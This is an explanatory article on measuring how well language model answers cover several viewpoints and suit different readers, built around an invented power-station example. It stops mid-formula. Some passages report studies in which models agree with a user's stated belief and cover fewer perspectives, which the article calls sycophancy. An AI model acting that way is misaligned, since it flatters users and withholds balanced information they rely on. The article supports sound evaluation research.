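# Measuring whether language model answers cover several perspectives and suit different audiences

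## What breadth of viewpoint and fit to audience mean

A large language model is a computer program trained on a vast body of text to write replies to questions. The simplest way to evaluate one is to ask it questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. This method suits arithmetic, chemistry and the dates of treaties, but it is of little help with questions on which informed people disagree. It also doesn't show whether the person who asked could use a correct answer. Evaluators therefore also score breadth of viewpoint, which is the extent to which an answer includes the considerations and positions that bear on the question, and fit to audience, which is how well the answer serves its readers.

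Take an invented case. Should a coastal town replace its gas-fired power station with offshore wind and batteries? An engineer at the grid company might ask this, and so might a town councillor or the chief executive of a local business. Suppose a model replies:

> Yes. Replacing the gas power station with wind turbines would cut the town's emissions, because the station releases carbon dioxide whenever it runs and turbines release none while they turn.

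Every statement of fact in that reply is true. But it covers emissions and nothing else, so a councillor who relied on it would go into the debate unaware of the cost, the fishing grounds or the risk of a windless week. Now suppose the model replies like this instead:

> Compare LCOE with the CCGT's marginal cost. Size the BESS for a 1-in-20-year wind lull and replace lost synchronous inertia. Credit abated CO2. Assess benthic and avian impact, displaced inshore fishing effort, seascape amenity and plant redundancies.

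An engineer could work from this answer, which covers cost, reliability, carbon, wildlife, fishing, the view and jobs. But the executive runs a cold-storage business and has to decide whether to buy a backup generator, and the answer doesn't include how often the freezers might lose power or what electricity would cost. Explaining the abbreviations (LCOE is the average cost of a unit of electricity over a plant's life, BESS the battery installation) would help a little, but relating them to the decision about the generator would help more.

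### Angles and viewpoints

Researchers use the word "perspective" for many different things. Daffara, Padó and Ceron (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Perspectives*, collected 227 papers, mostly on language technology, and found 15 concepts at work in them, among them ideology, stance, opinion, argument and frame. They keep "perspective" as the umbrella term. For scoring answers, one division beneath that umbrella matters most. An angle is a subject dimension from which a writer can treat a question, such as economic, environmental or technical. A viewpoint is a position on the question together with its reason, which some people hold or could defend. Each angle on the power station has room for opposing viewpoints:

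| Angle | A viewpoint for replacement | A viewpoint against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | Wind needs no fuel, so bills would stop following the price of gas | The town would carry debt on the turbines for decades |
| Environmental | The town's carbon emissions would fall | Construction would damage the seabed, and turbines kill birds |
| Technical | Batteries can cover the evening peak and short calms | No affordable battery would last through a windless week |
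| Community | Maintenance would bring skilled jobs to the harbour | The wind farm would close grounds that local boats fish |

Evaluators score an answer against a reference list of angles or viewpoints that they draw up beforehand. Coverage is the share of that list that the answer contains. If the table is the list, the emissions reply covers one angle of four and one viewpoint of eight. A reply that argued for wind on all four grounds would cover every angle but only half the viewpoints. The engineer's checklist covers all four angles but no viewpoints, because it neither takes nor reports a position. A coverage score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the list contains angles or viewpoints.

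Research on news and policy supports this. *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries* (2026) uses a standard set of 15 policy frames, including economics, morality, security and health, each a different angle on a story. A model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning search query about the same article under the same frame, which is possible only because a frame does not determine a position. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) compared models' feedback on proposed US federal rules with the comments that people and organisations had submitted. The models criticised the proposals broadly but in general terms, and only 18–30% of their feedback matched real comments. Most models also agreed far more with government commenters (up to 68% of their claims) than with labour unions (as little as 26%), a skew that counting angles alone would not detect.

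*How Different, or Different How?* (2026), a study of dialogue systems that show users alternative views, distinguishes viewpoints that differ in degree from those that differ in kind. Two residents who object to the debt, one mildly and one fiercely, differ in degree. A skipper who objects to losing fishing grounds differs from both in kind, although all three would be on the same side of a for-or-against scale.

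### One answer or many

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can produce a different answer each time. If five of a model's ten answers to the town's question favoured wind and the other five favoured gas, the answers would be varied as a set, but each person who asked would receive only one side.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that tuning a model can reduce the variety across its answers while increasing the breadth of viewpoint within each one. They put 434 contested yes-or-no questions to a raw version of the model Llama 2 and to the version its developer had tuned to act as a helpful assistant, and drew five answers to each question from each version. The raw model's answers mostly took one side or the other, while the tuned model's mostly presented both. The tuned model's five answers were also more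 alike, with roughly twice as much overlap in vocabulary on average.

Breadth of viewpoint is a property of a single answer, which is usually all a councillor reads. Variety across samples is a different property that is also worth studying. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread*, for example, compares the spread of many model outputs with the spread of human responses.

### Three kinds of pluralism

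Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced the terms that later researchers have adopted for these ideas. They first distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if it is conclusively verifiable or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would accept it. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The set of all reasonable answers to a question *x* is the Overton window *W(x)*, a term they borrow from political science, where it means the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

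A response shows Overton pluralism if it presents all of that window. An Overton-pluralistic model asked about the power station would set out in one reply the case for replacing it, the case for keeping it, and any other position that a fair number of people hold, such as waiting until batteries get cheaper.

Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to faithfully reflect an attribute someone gives it, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value. For example, a model told to answer from the inshore fishing fleet's perspective should make the fleet's case without caricaturing it.

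A model has distributional pluralism relative to a population if it gives each answer about as often as that population does, so that *P*(answer | question) is roughly the same for both. If 60% of residents want the wind farm, 25% want to keep the gas station and 15% want to wait, then a hundred separate replies from the model should divide in about those proportions.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026) stress in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that passing one of these tests is not evidence of passing another. Breadth of viewpoint corresponds to Overton pluralism, the least studied of the three by their count. They sorted 29 papers by objective, placing some under more than one. Of the resulting 38 entries, 4 were for Overton pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 18 for distributional pluralism.

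### What should survive a change of reader

Audience adaptation, the change in an answer when the intended reader changes, resembles steering. In both cases an evaluator adds a description of a person or group and looks for a difference in the output. The two differ in what should stay the same. A model steered towards the fishing fleet should argue the fleet's case and may leave out everyone else's. If the model is instead writing for a skipper, it should use familiar words and start with what affects the boats, but still include the fall in emissions and many neighbours' support for the turbines.

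Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Asking?*, make the same distinction for questions of fact, holding that phrasing and complexity may suit the asker but factual content should not change. Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, extend this distinction to contested matters. They had four models adapt 12 news articles for five audiences, including subject specialists and people aged 16–24 who get their news mainly from social media. One version of the instruction let the models change length, wording, tone, examples and order, but not the facts, how certain those facts were, or the balance between positions.

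That proved hard to obey. The models kept 69–78% of the details that a researcher, checking with a journalist, had marked as essential, and only 72–83% under the stricter instruction. No omission in any of the 480 adapted articles altered the main idea. In one case, a version for young readers explained a German plan to turn vacant buildings into affordable housing but left out that safety requirements would remain in force. The version for people with limited German included this detail.

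Experts can also receive less complete answers. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, asked six models how to quit smoking while posing as twelve people. Five of the six gave self-described experts fewer core facts than novices; with Claude Sonnet the averages were 2.7 and 4.2 out of seven. The invented people also differed in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the whole cause, and the researchers counted facts by matching phrases. They propose a "factual floor", a set of facts that every user should get when relevant, while tone and vocabulary can vary. They add that the floor cannot be identical for everyone because a reader's circumstances sometimes change which facts apply. For example, US guidance does not recommend prescription drugs for quitting to minors.

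The range of views can also narrow, particularly when the model has information about the reader's beliefs and not just their occupation. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, found that models covered fewer perspectives once they were given a user's belief. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of truth or balance. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a model's output may therefore look pluralistic overall while each user gets their own opinion back. Steering a model toward a group's opinions can also affect sycophancy. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, conditioned four models to give the opinions of 13 demographic groups, then tested them on prompts that didn't indicate any group, including trivia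 questions. Sycophancy rose or fell depending on the group and the measure.

Wu and Bodhwani observe that steering a model can change its answers without making them faithful to the target. Similarly, a model can give an engineer and an executive very different answers that suit neither of them. Audience fit, meaning how well one answer serves one stated kind of reader, therefore needs its own score.

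### Neutrality, accuracy and length

Whether a broad answer is also neutral depends on the definition of neutrality. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, defines it in eight parts, including presenting all significant viewpoints fairly, avoiding judgemental language and separating facts from opinions. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define it by how people receive the answer. They consider the answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less, and call neutral the one that the two sides approve of most equally. Adding a viewpoint never reduces coverage, but it can make an answer less neutral by this definition, because including one group's view may lower another group's approval. Breadth and neutrality can still coincide, as in their study of 7,434 Americans, where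 replies with a short paragraph for each side came out as most neutral more often than any other type.

There is less evidence that breadth and neutrality diverge in practice. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on 15 political questions and found that those with broader coverage tended to seem more slanted to people. The correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off, but the paper's explanation, that a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while omitting minority views, is plausible.

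An answer can mention every viewpoint without weighing them evenly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) scored models' reasoning about clinical cases against the values that physicians brought to those cases. The models averaged 0.85 for mentioning the relevant values and 0.62 for the emphasis they gave each one.

Accuracy is easier to separate from breadth. The emissions reply was accurate but narrow, and another reply could cover all eight viewpoints in the table and get the price of the turbines wrong. Breadth is also the wrong thing to demand when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a gas station emits carbon dioxide. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window leads to false balance, so evaluators can pair coverage with validity, the share of the viewpoints in the answer that belong to the reference list. If a model added two baseless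 objections to the eight viewpoints in the table, it would keep its full coverage, but its validity would drop to 0.8.

Length is harder to separate from breadth, because a longer answer has room for more viewpoints. Lake and colleagues found that tuning made answers broader, but the answers also grew about eleven times longer. Still, eight plain sentences could cover all eight viewpoints, while a thousand words on carbon dioxide would cover only one. Brevity does not guarantee fit to an audience either. In *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), language models ranked written explanations of medical predictions for particular audiences, and placed those tailored to the audience above one that was merely concise.

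### Tools for measuring

A rubric is a set of written criteria, with a scale or checklist, for scoring an answer. Akpinar and colleagues wrote one that grades language as basic, moderate or advanced and includes a yes-or-no item on whether the complexity matches the reader's expertise. A model judge is a language model that scores other models' answers, often with a rubric in its instructions. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores put the same items in the same order, from 1 for an identical order through 0 for no relationship to −1 for a reversed one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked eight models by human ratings and by a model judge's predictions, and report a correlation of 0.88 between the two rankings. Chance-corrected agreement is the agreement between two raters beyond what their rating habits would produce by chance, and its most common form is Cohen's kappa. When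 Yu and colleagues checked an automated test of whether a detail had survived rewriting, the test matched human judgement in 91% of 103 cases, with a kappa of 0.82.

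## Drawing up the list of perspectives an answer should cover

A coverage score depends on the reference list as much as on the answer. If the list leaves out the fishing fleet's perspective, an answer that ignores it can still get full marks. Whoever draws up the list has to find possible perspectives, decide how finely to divide them, and decide which ones a good answer can omit.

The coastal town example needs only three angles, each with two opposing viewpoints, to show how these decisions affect a score. Jobs and bills both go under economics here, and fishing goes with seabirds.

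| Angle | A viewpoint for replacement | A viewpoint against it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The town's emissions would fall | The turbines would harm seabirds and fishing |
| Economic | The port would gain new jobs | Household bills would rise |
| Technical | The wind farm could reuse the gas station's grid connection | Supply could fail in long calm spells |

Suppose a model replies:

> Wind would cut the town's emissions and bring new jobs to the port. But the batteries could run flat in a long calm spell, so the council should find out how often such spells occur.

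This reply touches on all three angles but covers only three of the six viewpoints, so it scores 1.0 against the angles and 0.5 against the viewpoints. It sounds balanced because it raises a doubt after two points in favour, but a councillor would learn nothing from it about bills, about seabirds and boats, or about the grid connection the town already has.

Evaluators can take the perspectives on their list from experts, comments that stakeholders have filed, debate websites or a language model. Some instead search crowd discussions and web documents, or sort survey participants into groups that think alike.

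### Angles chosen by experts

Experts can choose one fixed set of angles for a whole field. This kind of list takes the least work because the same set works for any question in the field, and it makes scores on different questions comparable. The 15 policy frames that news researchers use are one example.

A fixed set of perspectives can also show which ones models tend to omit. In *Sustainability Bias in Utility and Infrastructure Related Large Language Model Queries*, Kuehne and Basler (2024) examined models' answers to questions about utilities and infrastructure. According to a summary in *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* by Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025), the answers generally represented the social side of sustainability well but often needed further prompting to deal adequately with the economic and environmental sides. An answer about the power station with that weakness might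 discuss local acceptance at length but cover bills and emissions only after a follow-up question.

But a list of perspectives may cover some groups' concerns better than others'. Spangher and colleagues sorted the claims in public comments on proposed US federal rules under eight main concerns: environment, health, fairness, cost, law, safety, science and procedure. Law firms made mostly legal claims (67%) and industry mostly economic ones (63%). Safety was the largest concern of labour unions, at 39% of their claims, but made up no more than 3% of any other group's. A list without safety would therefore miss far more of the unions' claims than of any other group's. Even with all eight concerns on the list, about 20% of the claims from individuals fit none of them, compared with 4% of those from law firms.

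A good part of these differences remained when Spangher and colleagues compared groups that had commented on the same rule. The average distance between two groups' distributions was 0.18 within a rule, compared with 0.42 across rules.

Experts' angles also don't include positions, so someone still has to find out what people think about the cost or the seabirds.

### Comments filed by stakeholders

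Public comments contain positions and reasons from people a decision may affect. US federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before issuing the final version. Spangher and colleagues built DOCKET from this process, a dataset of 42.3 million comments to 44 agencies from 2016 to 2026. They grouped near-identical comments to limit the influence of mass campaigns, then used language models to extract 13.6 million claims and match claims with the specific requirements in each proposal.

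The benchmark contains 558 rulemakings with 43,371 distinct human claims. A model reads a proposed rule and writes feedback on how it should change, and a second model judges which claims in the feedback match human claims. Without special prompting, the five models tested covered 27–40% of the human claims. Asking each model to write as seven kinds of stakeholder and pooling the results raised coverage to 46–60% for the four models with reported pooled coverage. Much of that gain came from writing more, as most of the models produced three to six times as many claims. The share of the models' claims that matched a human one, which corresponds to validity, rose by at most 2.2 percentage points.

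The benchmark also measures whose side a model takes. For each stakeholder group, the researchers count the pairs in which a model's claim and a human claim make a point about the same thing, then calculate:

*agreement = same side ÷ (same side + opposite side)*

If a model addresses ten of the unions' points and sides with the unions on four, its agreement with them is 40%, even if the unions made a hundred other points that the model never mentioned. The range from 68% agreement with government to 26% with labour unions was calculated this way, and its two ends come from different models. GPT-5's range was narrower, from 68% for industry to 61% for labour. Overall agreement was 43–66% for the models and 75% for human commenters judged against one another. Agreement and coverage need separate scores because a model can side with a group on the one point it raises and miss everything else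 the group cares about.

Comments are a useful source because they can be detailed and can influence the requirements agencies adopt. About 30% of those in DOCKET had technical content, such as citations of statutes. Agencies adopted the wording of 11% of the matched comments on requirements they modified, and of 26% of those on requirements they added. A list that draws on comments is likely to include objections that an outsider wouldn't think of.

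A list drawn from comments may still be incomplete. Between 55% and 63% of the models' claims addressed a topic that commenters had raised but made a point that no commenter had made. A strict validity score counts all of these claims against the model. Some may be irrelevant, but others may be good points that nobody submitted. Spangher and colleagues call their benchmark descriptive, meaning that it compares models with what people said without assuming that those people were right.

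### Debate collections

Most questions have never been through a public consultation, but people may have argued about them online. On the website Kialo, users enter short arguments for and against a claim, so the arguments are already separated and sorted by side. The discussion site Reddit has far more text in everyday language, but it lacks this structure.

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) combined opinions from Kialo with comments from Reddit in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics, 373 for and 389 against. For each topic, they gathered up to 2,000 comments from the 20 most relevant Reddit threads, then matched each opinion with the five comments closest to it in meaning. GPT-4o used the style and details of those comments to write five longer versions of each opinion, each about 100 words long. The resulting 3,810 passages resemble forum posts. Human raters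 checked 100 of them and gave an average score of 4.92 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original opinion. The Reddit comments were often only loosely related to the topic, with an average relevance of 3.31.

Each topic had between 4 and 18 opinions, with an average of 7.6, which suggests roughly how long a list for one question might be. But a for-and-against collection has its own gaps. It has no natural place for the resident who wants to wait until batteries get cheaper, and it doesn't show who holds an opinion or how many people do. A general debate about wind power is also unlikely to include the grid connection at one town's gas station, so an evaluator would have to add local arguments by hand.

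### A model asked who is missing

A language model can suggest perspectives on any question in seconds, even one that nobody has debated. Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this in *The Empty Chair* with 19 students at a three-day assembly on how their university should meet its climate commitments. The students had signed up because they cared about the subject, and no staff took part, so the group lacked some perspectives. The researchers' tool transcribed the discussion and described three absent people whom the decisions might affect. For each of them, it could then generate points of disagreement, missing perspectives and a question for a panel of experts.

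The invented people were often owners of small local businesses, or university staff who would have to carry out the plans. Delegates valued the views this raised, and some groups added questions for the panel about the cost to small businesses. But some found the generated questions too general, and one delegate warned that the tool could become "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices".

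DOCKET provides larger-scale evidence that models' suggestions are general and mild. Of GPT-5-mini's claims about proposed rules, 60% concerned procedure, compared with 16% of human claims. Only 5% opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30% of human claims. In the benchmark, about three quarters of unions' claims were about safety, a higher share than in DOCKET as a whole, but only 6% of the models' claims were. Telling a model to write as a union changed the side it took more than the arguments it used. A model could therefore put the fishing fleet on the town's list but have it complain about the consultation timetable, when the skippers actually object to losing their best fishing grounds.

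The list may also depend on which model the evaluator uses. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) gave five models questionnaires about business and the environment. All five strongly favoured working with suppliers and customers on environmental goals, but Claude, GPT and Mistral rejected a statement that nothing else matters if stockholders are unhappy, while LLaMA and DeepSeek largely agreed with it. Ratings also shifted when the researchers told the models to answer as employees of firms with different cultures. Rating a statement is a different task from listing viewpoints, but these results are a reason to collect suggestions from several models and under several roles.

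A list written by models also rewards other models for saying what models usually say. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, tried to limit this problem when they drew up a list of climate solutions. They collected 105,600 short answers from a range of models, including versions that developers had not yet tuned, because tuning tends to narrow what a model mentions. From these they extracted 95,568 different key terms. An algorithm grouped a sample of 12,000 terms, the researchers corrected and labelled the groups by hand, and a program assigned the remaining terms to them. This produced 48 topics, and a manual check found that 89% of assignments were right. The list suited their purpose of comparing models with one another, but it would be limited as a reference list for breadth, because hand-sorting cannot add a solution that no model mentioned.

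### How finely to divide views

Candidate entries overlap, whatever their source, and people find it hard to say where one view ends and the next begins. In one of the tests that Nie and colleagues built from their passages, a reader counts the distinct opinions in a paragraph that combines several passages. Humans gave the exact number only 44% of the time and were off by one opinion on average. The best of twelve models gave the exact number 36% of the time. In one paragraph, eight passages expressed four opinions, and four of the eight were versions of the same complaint, that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. On the paragraphs that every model got wrong, 72% of the models' answers were too high, apparently because the models counted rewordings as new opinions.

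Recognising an opinion from a list was much easier. Given a passage and all the opinions on its topic, humans picked the opinion it came from 91% of the time, and the best model did so 85% of the time. This is a reason to write the list before scoring instead of asking a judge how many viewpoints an answer contains. Most of the remaining errors came from confusing similar opinions on the same side. For example, one passage about trophy hunting came from the opinion that hunting helps conservation, but it also mentioned money for local communities, which was listed as a separate opinion.

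The town's list has a similar problem because one of its six entries covers both seabirds and fishing. Suppose an answer mentions emissions, port jobs, calm spells and seabirds, but not fishing. If the judge gives full credit for half the entry, coverage is 4/6, or 0.67. If the judge gives none, it is 3/6, or 0.50. If the entry is split in two, the same answer scores 4/7, or 0.57.

Splitting viewpoints unevenly can also bias the list towards one side. If an evaluator divides "bills would rise" into the debt on the turbines, the price of batteries and the cost of backup power, the list has three viewpoints for replacement and five against. An answer that gives only the case against would then score 5/8, while one that gives only the case in favour would score 3/8.

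One way to decide whether two views need separate entries is to ask whether a person could sensibly hold one and reject the other. A bird charity might object to the turbines but welcome a reduction in fishing, so concerns about seabirds and concerns about boats should be listed separately. The three complaints about cost are harder to separate, and most residents would probably recognise all of them as a worry about bills.

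Splitting views into single reasons has a cost of its own, which is that it hides how people combine them. A resident might accept higher bills for the sake of lower emissions and still oppose the wind farm because of the seabirds. Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, studied combinations of this sort in reviews of 100 books from the website Goodreads. They divided human reviews into sentences and grouped similar sentences about the same book into aspects. One such group contained remarks about how long the author takes to write each book. They define the perspective of a review as its mix of aspects:

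*p* = (*n*₁/*N*, *n*₂/*N*, …, *n*ₖ/*N*)

Here *n*₁ is the number of sentences on the first aspect, *k* is the number of aspects, and *N* is the number of sentences on any aspect. A review with six sentences about the plot and two about the characters would have the perspective (0.75, 0.25). The researchers then sorted the reviews of each book into five groups, each containing reviews with similar perspectives.

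Five models wrote 100 reviews of each book. When Gemini 2.5 wrote as a different invented person each time, its reviews mentioned 98% of the aspects humans had raised but covered only 34% of the groups of mixes. Human reviews set aside for comparison covered 98% of those groups, and no model exceeded 52% with any prompt. The models thus mentioned most of the separate concerns but rarely reproduced the different ways readers weigh them.

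This finding concerns many texts taken together, so a single answer about the power station need not reproduce every resident's mix of concerns. A mix of aspects is also not a position, and the groupings sometimes put praise and complaint together. But when a common combination leads to a distinct position, such as building the turbines farther out to spare the birds and the boats, it deserves its own entry in the reference list.

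### Whose views count as reasonable

One of Sorensen and colleagues' grounds for calling a view reasonable is that a significant part of the population agrees with it. The evaluator still has to decide which population to use and how large a part is significant. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, of whom 40 fish for a living. A threshold of 5% would require 500 supporters, so the fleet's objection would be left off the list unless others shared it, even though the wind farm would affect the fleet more than almost anyone. The result would be very different if the evaluator counted only people who work in the harbour. It therefore makes sense to consider how much a view's holders stand to lose, as well as how many of them there are, when deciding whether to include it.

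Each source of entries also favours certain people. Comments come from people with the time and knowledge to file them, and a few disputes can dominate the total. One agency, the Federal Communications Commission, received 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments in DOCKET. Grouping near-copies reduces that imbalance but discards information about how many people agreed.

An evaluator could instead list only the claims that drew an official response, since courts require US agencies to respond to significant comments. Spangher and colleagues linked about 18% of comments to a response. But they also cite the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that well-funded participants dominate the process by writing in the technical and legal terms that agencies must address. Filtering by response could therefore keep the law firms' points and drop many from ordinary residents.

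Asking a model to speak for absent groups is risky because, as Fulay and Roy note, models predict the opinions of minority groups less accurately and can caricature them. It is safer to have the model name groups the evaluator has overlooked, and then to ask members of those groups what they think.

### When to leave out a fringe claim

The number of people who believe a factual claim doesn't determine whether it is true. Suppose that 2,000 residents sign a petition claiming that wind turbines give off more carbon dioxide as they turn than the gas power station does. They are a significant part of the town, but the evidence against their claim is conclusive. Whether to replace the station is still a contested question, even though this claim within it is false. The distinction between correct and reasonable answers therefore has to apply to each claim within a question, as well as to the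 question as a whole.

If the petition's claim goes on the list as a seventh viewpoint, an answer that covers the other six drops from full coverage to 6/7, or 0.86. A model could then raise its score through false balance, by presenting a falsehood as a respectable opinion. If the claim stays off the list, an answer that presents it alongside the six loses validity. An answer that mentions the claim to correct it should lose nothing, so the judge's instructions need to cover that case.

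A bad claim may be close to a reasonable concern. Manufacturing and installing turbines causes emissions, and a resident can fairly ask how long the wind farm would take to offset them. That concern could go on the list even though the petition's claim should not. Value judgements need a different test, because evidence about how many seabirds the turbines are likely to kill can't settle how many deaths the town should accept for lower emissions.

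Entries are difficult to judge when the evidence is incomplete or changing. For example, "Supply could fail in long calm spells" depends on the weather record and battery prices, and it may stop being a serious objection if storage becomes cheap enough. Removing the claim too early would penalise answers that raise a legitimate doubt, but outdated answers would be rewarded if it stayed on the list too long. An evaluator who is unsure can calculate coverage with and without the disputed entry. If the order of the models changes, anyone who uses the ranking should know that it depends on that one judgement.

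## Scoring coverage by comparing the answer with written viewpoints

An evaluator can score an answer against a reference list of viewpoints in four steps: split the answer into separate claims, merge claims that make the same point, match the remaining claims to entries on the list, and count the matches. Researchers usually use a language model for the first three steps, because doing them by hand for thousands of answers takes too long.

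Here is another invented reply about the power station, to score against the list of six viewpoints:

> Wind would cut the town's emissions and bring new jobs to the port. The turbines could use the gas station's grid connection, and visitors might come to see them. But families' monthly electricity bills would rise.

The reply contains six claims. The last two make the same point in different words, so merging them leaves five viewpoints. Four of them are on the list: emissions, jobs, the grid connection and bills. The fifth, about visitors, isn't. The reply also misses two entries, the long calm spells and the harm to seabirds and fishing.

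### Coverage and validity

Let *H* be the set of viewpoints on the reference list and *M* the set of viewpoints in the model's answer. The overlap, *M* ∩ *H*, is the set of viewpoints in both, and vertical bars give the size of a set. Wu and Bodhwani define the two scores as follows, here with the town's numbers added:

*coverage* = |*M* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*H*| = 4/6 = 0.67

*validity* = |*M* ∩ *H*| ÷ |*M*| = 4/5 = 0.80

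A model could easily game either score if it were used alone. It could reach full coverage by listing thirty points, sensible or not, that included the six on the list, but its validity would be only 6/30, or 0.20. A model that replied only that emissions would fall would have perfect validity but coverage of 1/6.

Merging also prevents repetition from inflating validity. If the evaluator had counted the two claims about bills separately, validity would have risen to 5/6, and a model could raise it further by repeating a listed viewpoint in new words. Repetition can't raise coverage, because each viewpoint on the list counts only once.

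Search engineers call coverage "recall" and validity "precision", and often combine them into their harmonic mean, F1. The town's reply has an F1 of 0.73. F1 is convenient for ranking models, but it doesn't show whether an answer left out important views or added baseless ones.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measures a similar pair of quantities across many short texts instead of within one answer. One task was to think of alternative uses for common objects, such as a rope. The coverage score was the share of human responses that were close in meaning to at least one of the model's. The counterpart of validity was the share of the model's responses that were close to at least one human response. When the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, average coverage across five models rose from 0.21 to 0.50,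 while the share of model responses close to a human one fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

They also compared a second sample of human responses with the first, and it scored 0.89 for coverage and 0.90 for the share within range. So about one human response in ten was unlike anything in the reference sample, which is another reason not to demand perfect validity. An evaluator who sees the point about visitors in many answers should consider adding it to the list.

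A single claim can also match two entries. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model's suggestion to lasso cattle matches two human responses, one about cattle and one about "cows and steer". If the town's list had separate entries for seabirds and fishing, one claim that the turbines would harm both would match two entries. The evaluator should then count matched entries for coverage and matched claims for validity, so the two numerators may differ.

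### Weighting viewpoints by their support

Plain coverage treats a viewpoint that a third of the town holds the same as one that hardly anyone holds. If a survey asks residents for their main concern, the evaluator can weight each viewpoint by the share of residents who name it. With invented shares, the town's reply looks like this:

| Viewpoint | Share of residents | In the reply? |
|---|---|---|
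| The town's emissions would fall | 35% | Yes |
| Household bills would rise | 25% | Yes |
| The port would gain new jobs | 15% | Yes |
| Supply could fail in long calm spells | 10% | No |
| The turbines would harm seabirds and fishing | 10% | No |
| The wind farm could reuse the grid connection | 5% | Yes |

Weighted coverage is the sum of the shares of the viewpoints that the answer contains:

*weighted coverage* = 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80

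The weighted score is higher than the plain score of 0.67 because the two missing viewpoints have fewer supporters than the average viewpoint. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report both a plain score and one weighted by each group's share.

Weighting makes the score less sensitive to how finely the evaluator divides the list. If the evaluator splits the entry on seabirds and fishing, which the reply misses, into two, the reply's plain coverage falls from 4/6 to 4/7. Its weighted coverage stays at 0.80 because the two new entries share the old entry's 10% weight.

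A drawback of weighting is that a model's score drops little when it ignores small groups. An answer that gave only the three most popular viewpoints would have a weighted coverage of 0.75 but a plain coverage of 0.50. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring separately how often models include low-frequency viewpoints, since an aggregate score can hide their omission. The weights also require a survey of the right population, and many questions have no such survey.

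### Deciding whether a claim matches

Many evaluators match claims by entailment. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. For example, "Families would pay more for electricity each month" entails "Household bills would rise". "Batteries are expensive" doesn't entail it, because a grant might pay for the batteries. A careless judge could still accept the match because both claims are about money. A judge that is too lenient credits an answer with viewpoints it doesn't contain, while one that is too strict misses viewpoints in unfamiliar wording.

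In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026), a study of models that answer questions from politically framed sources, the coverage scoring was probably too strict in one comparison. Qwen2-7B and the newer Qwen3-32B wrote answers of about the same length (94 and 93 words) with similar numbers of separate facts (21.8 and 19.5), but the newer model's coverage was 19 percentage points lower. The suggested explanation is that newer models paraphrase and generalise more, so each fact is less likely to match the reference. If so, some of the gap comes from the matching method rather than from a difference in what readers would learn. Reading a sample of the unmatched facts by hand would be an easy way to check.

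Concessions cause a different kind of error. Nie and colleagues found that models often misclassify them. For example, "The turbines may kill some seabirds, but the town should build them anyway" includes the objection about seabirds but argues for the turbines. The objection should count towards coverage, because a councillor would learn of it from the answer. But an evaluator checking which side the answer favours would have to classify the sentence as support.

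Even a consistent judge needs a threshold for how similar two texts must be to match, and the choice of threshold can change the score a great deal. Yang and colleagues represent each text as a point in a space where texts with similar meanings are close together, and count two texts as a match if they are within a set distance. They based that distance on the typical gaps between neighbouring human responses. On the task about everyday objects, increasing it from the 25th to the 75th percentile of those gaps raised the models' coverage from 21% to 60% of the human level.

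The models remained below the human level at every distance threshold tested, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. A standalone claim that a model covers half of the human viewpoints would depend on it heavily. Evaluators can get a human baseline by running a second set of human texts through the same matching process.

### DebateQA: can a small model restate the viewpoints?

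Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) developed an early method that avoids explicit matching. In *DEBATEQA*, they collected 2,941 debatable questions, such as whether birth order influences personality, and wrote several "partial answers" to each. A partial answer gives one viewpoint and explains it in up to 300 words.

To produce the partial answers, the researchers searched the web for each question and kept three to five documents from domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the viewpoints from these documents and wrote the explanations. Three annotators then checked that each partial answer followed from the documents and addressed the question from a particular perspective. The researchers removed 767 partial answers that at least two annotators rejected, leaving 10,873, or between three and four per question.

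To score an answer, they give it to a small language model with the instruction "Please restate." They don't let the small model write anything. Instead, they measure how probable it finds each partial answer as a continuation. If the answer under test already explains that firstborns score higher on intelligence tests, a partial answer about firstborns' intelligence should be easy to predict. The measure is perplexity:

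*perplexity* = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*yᵢ* | answer, earlier tokens))

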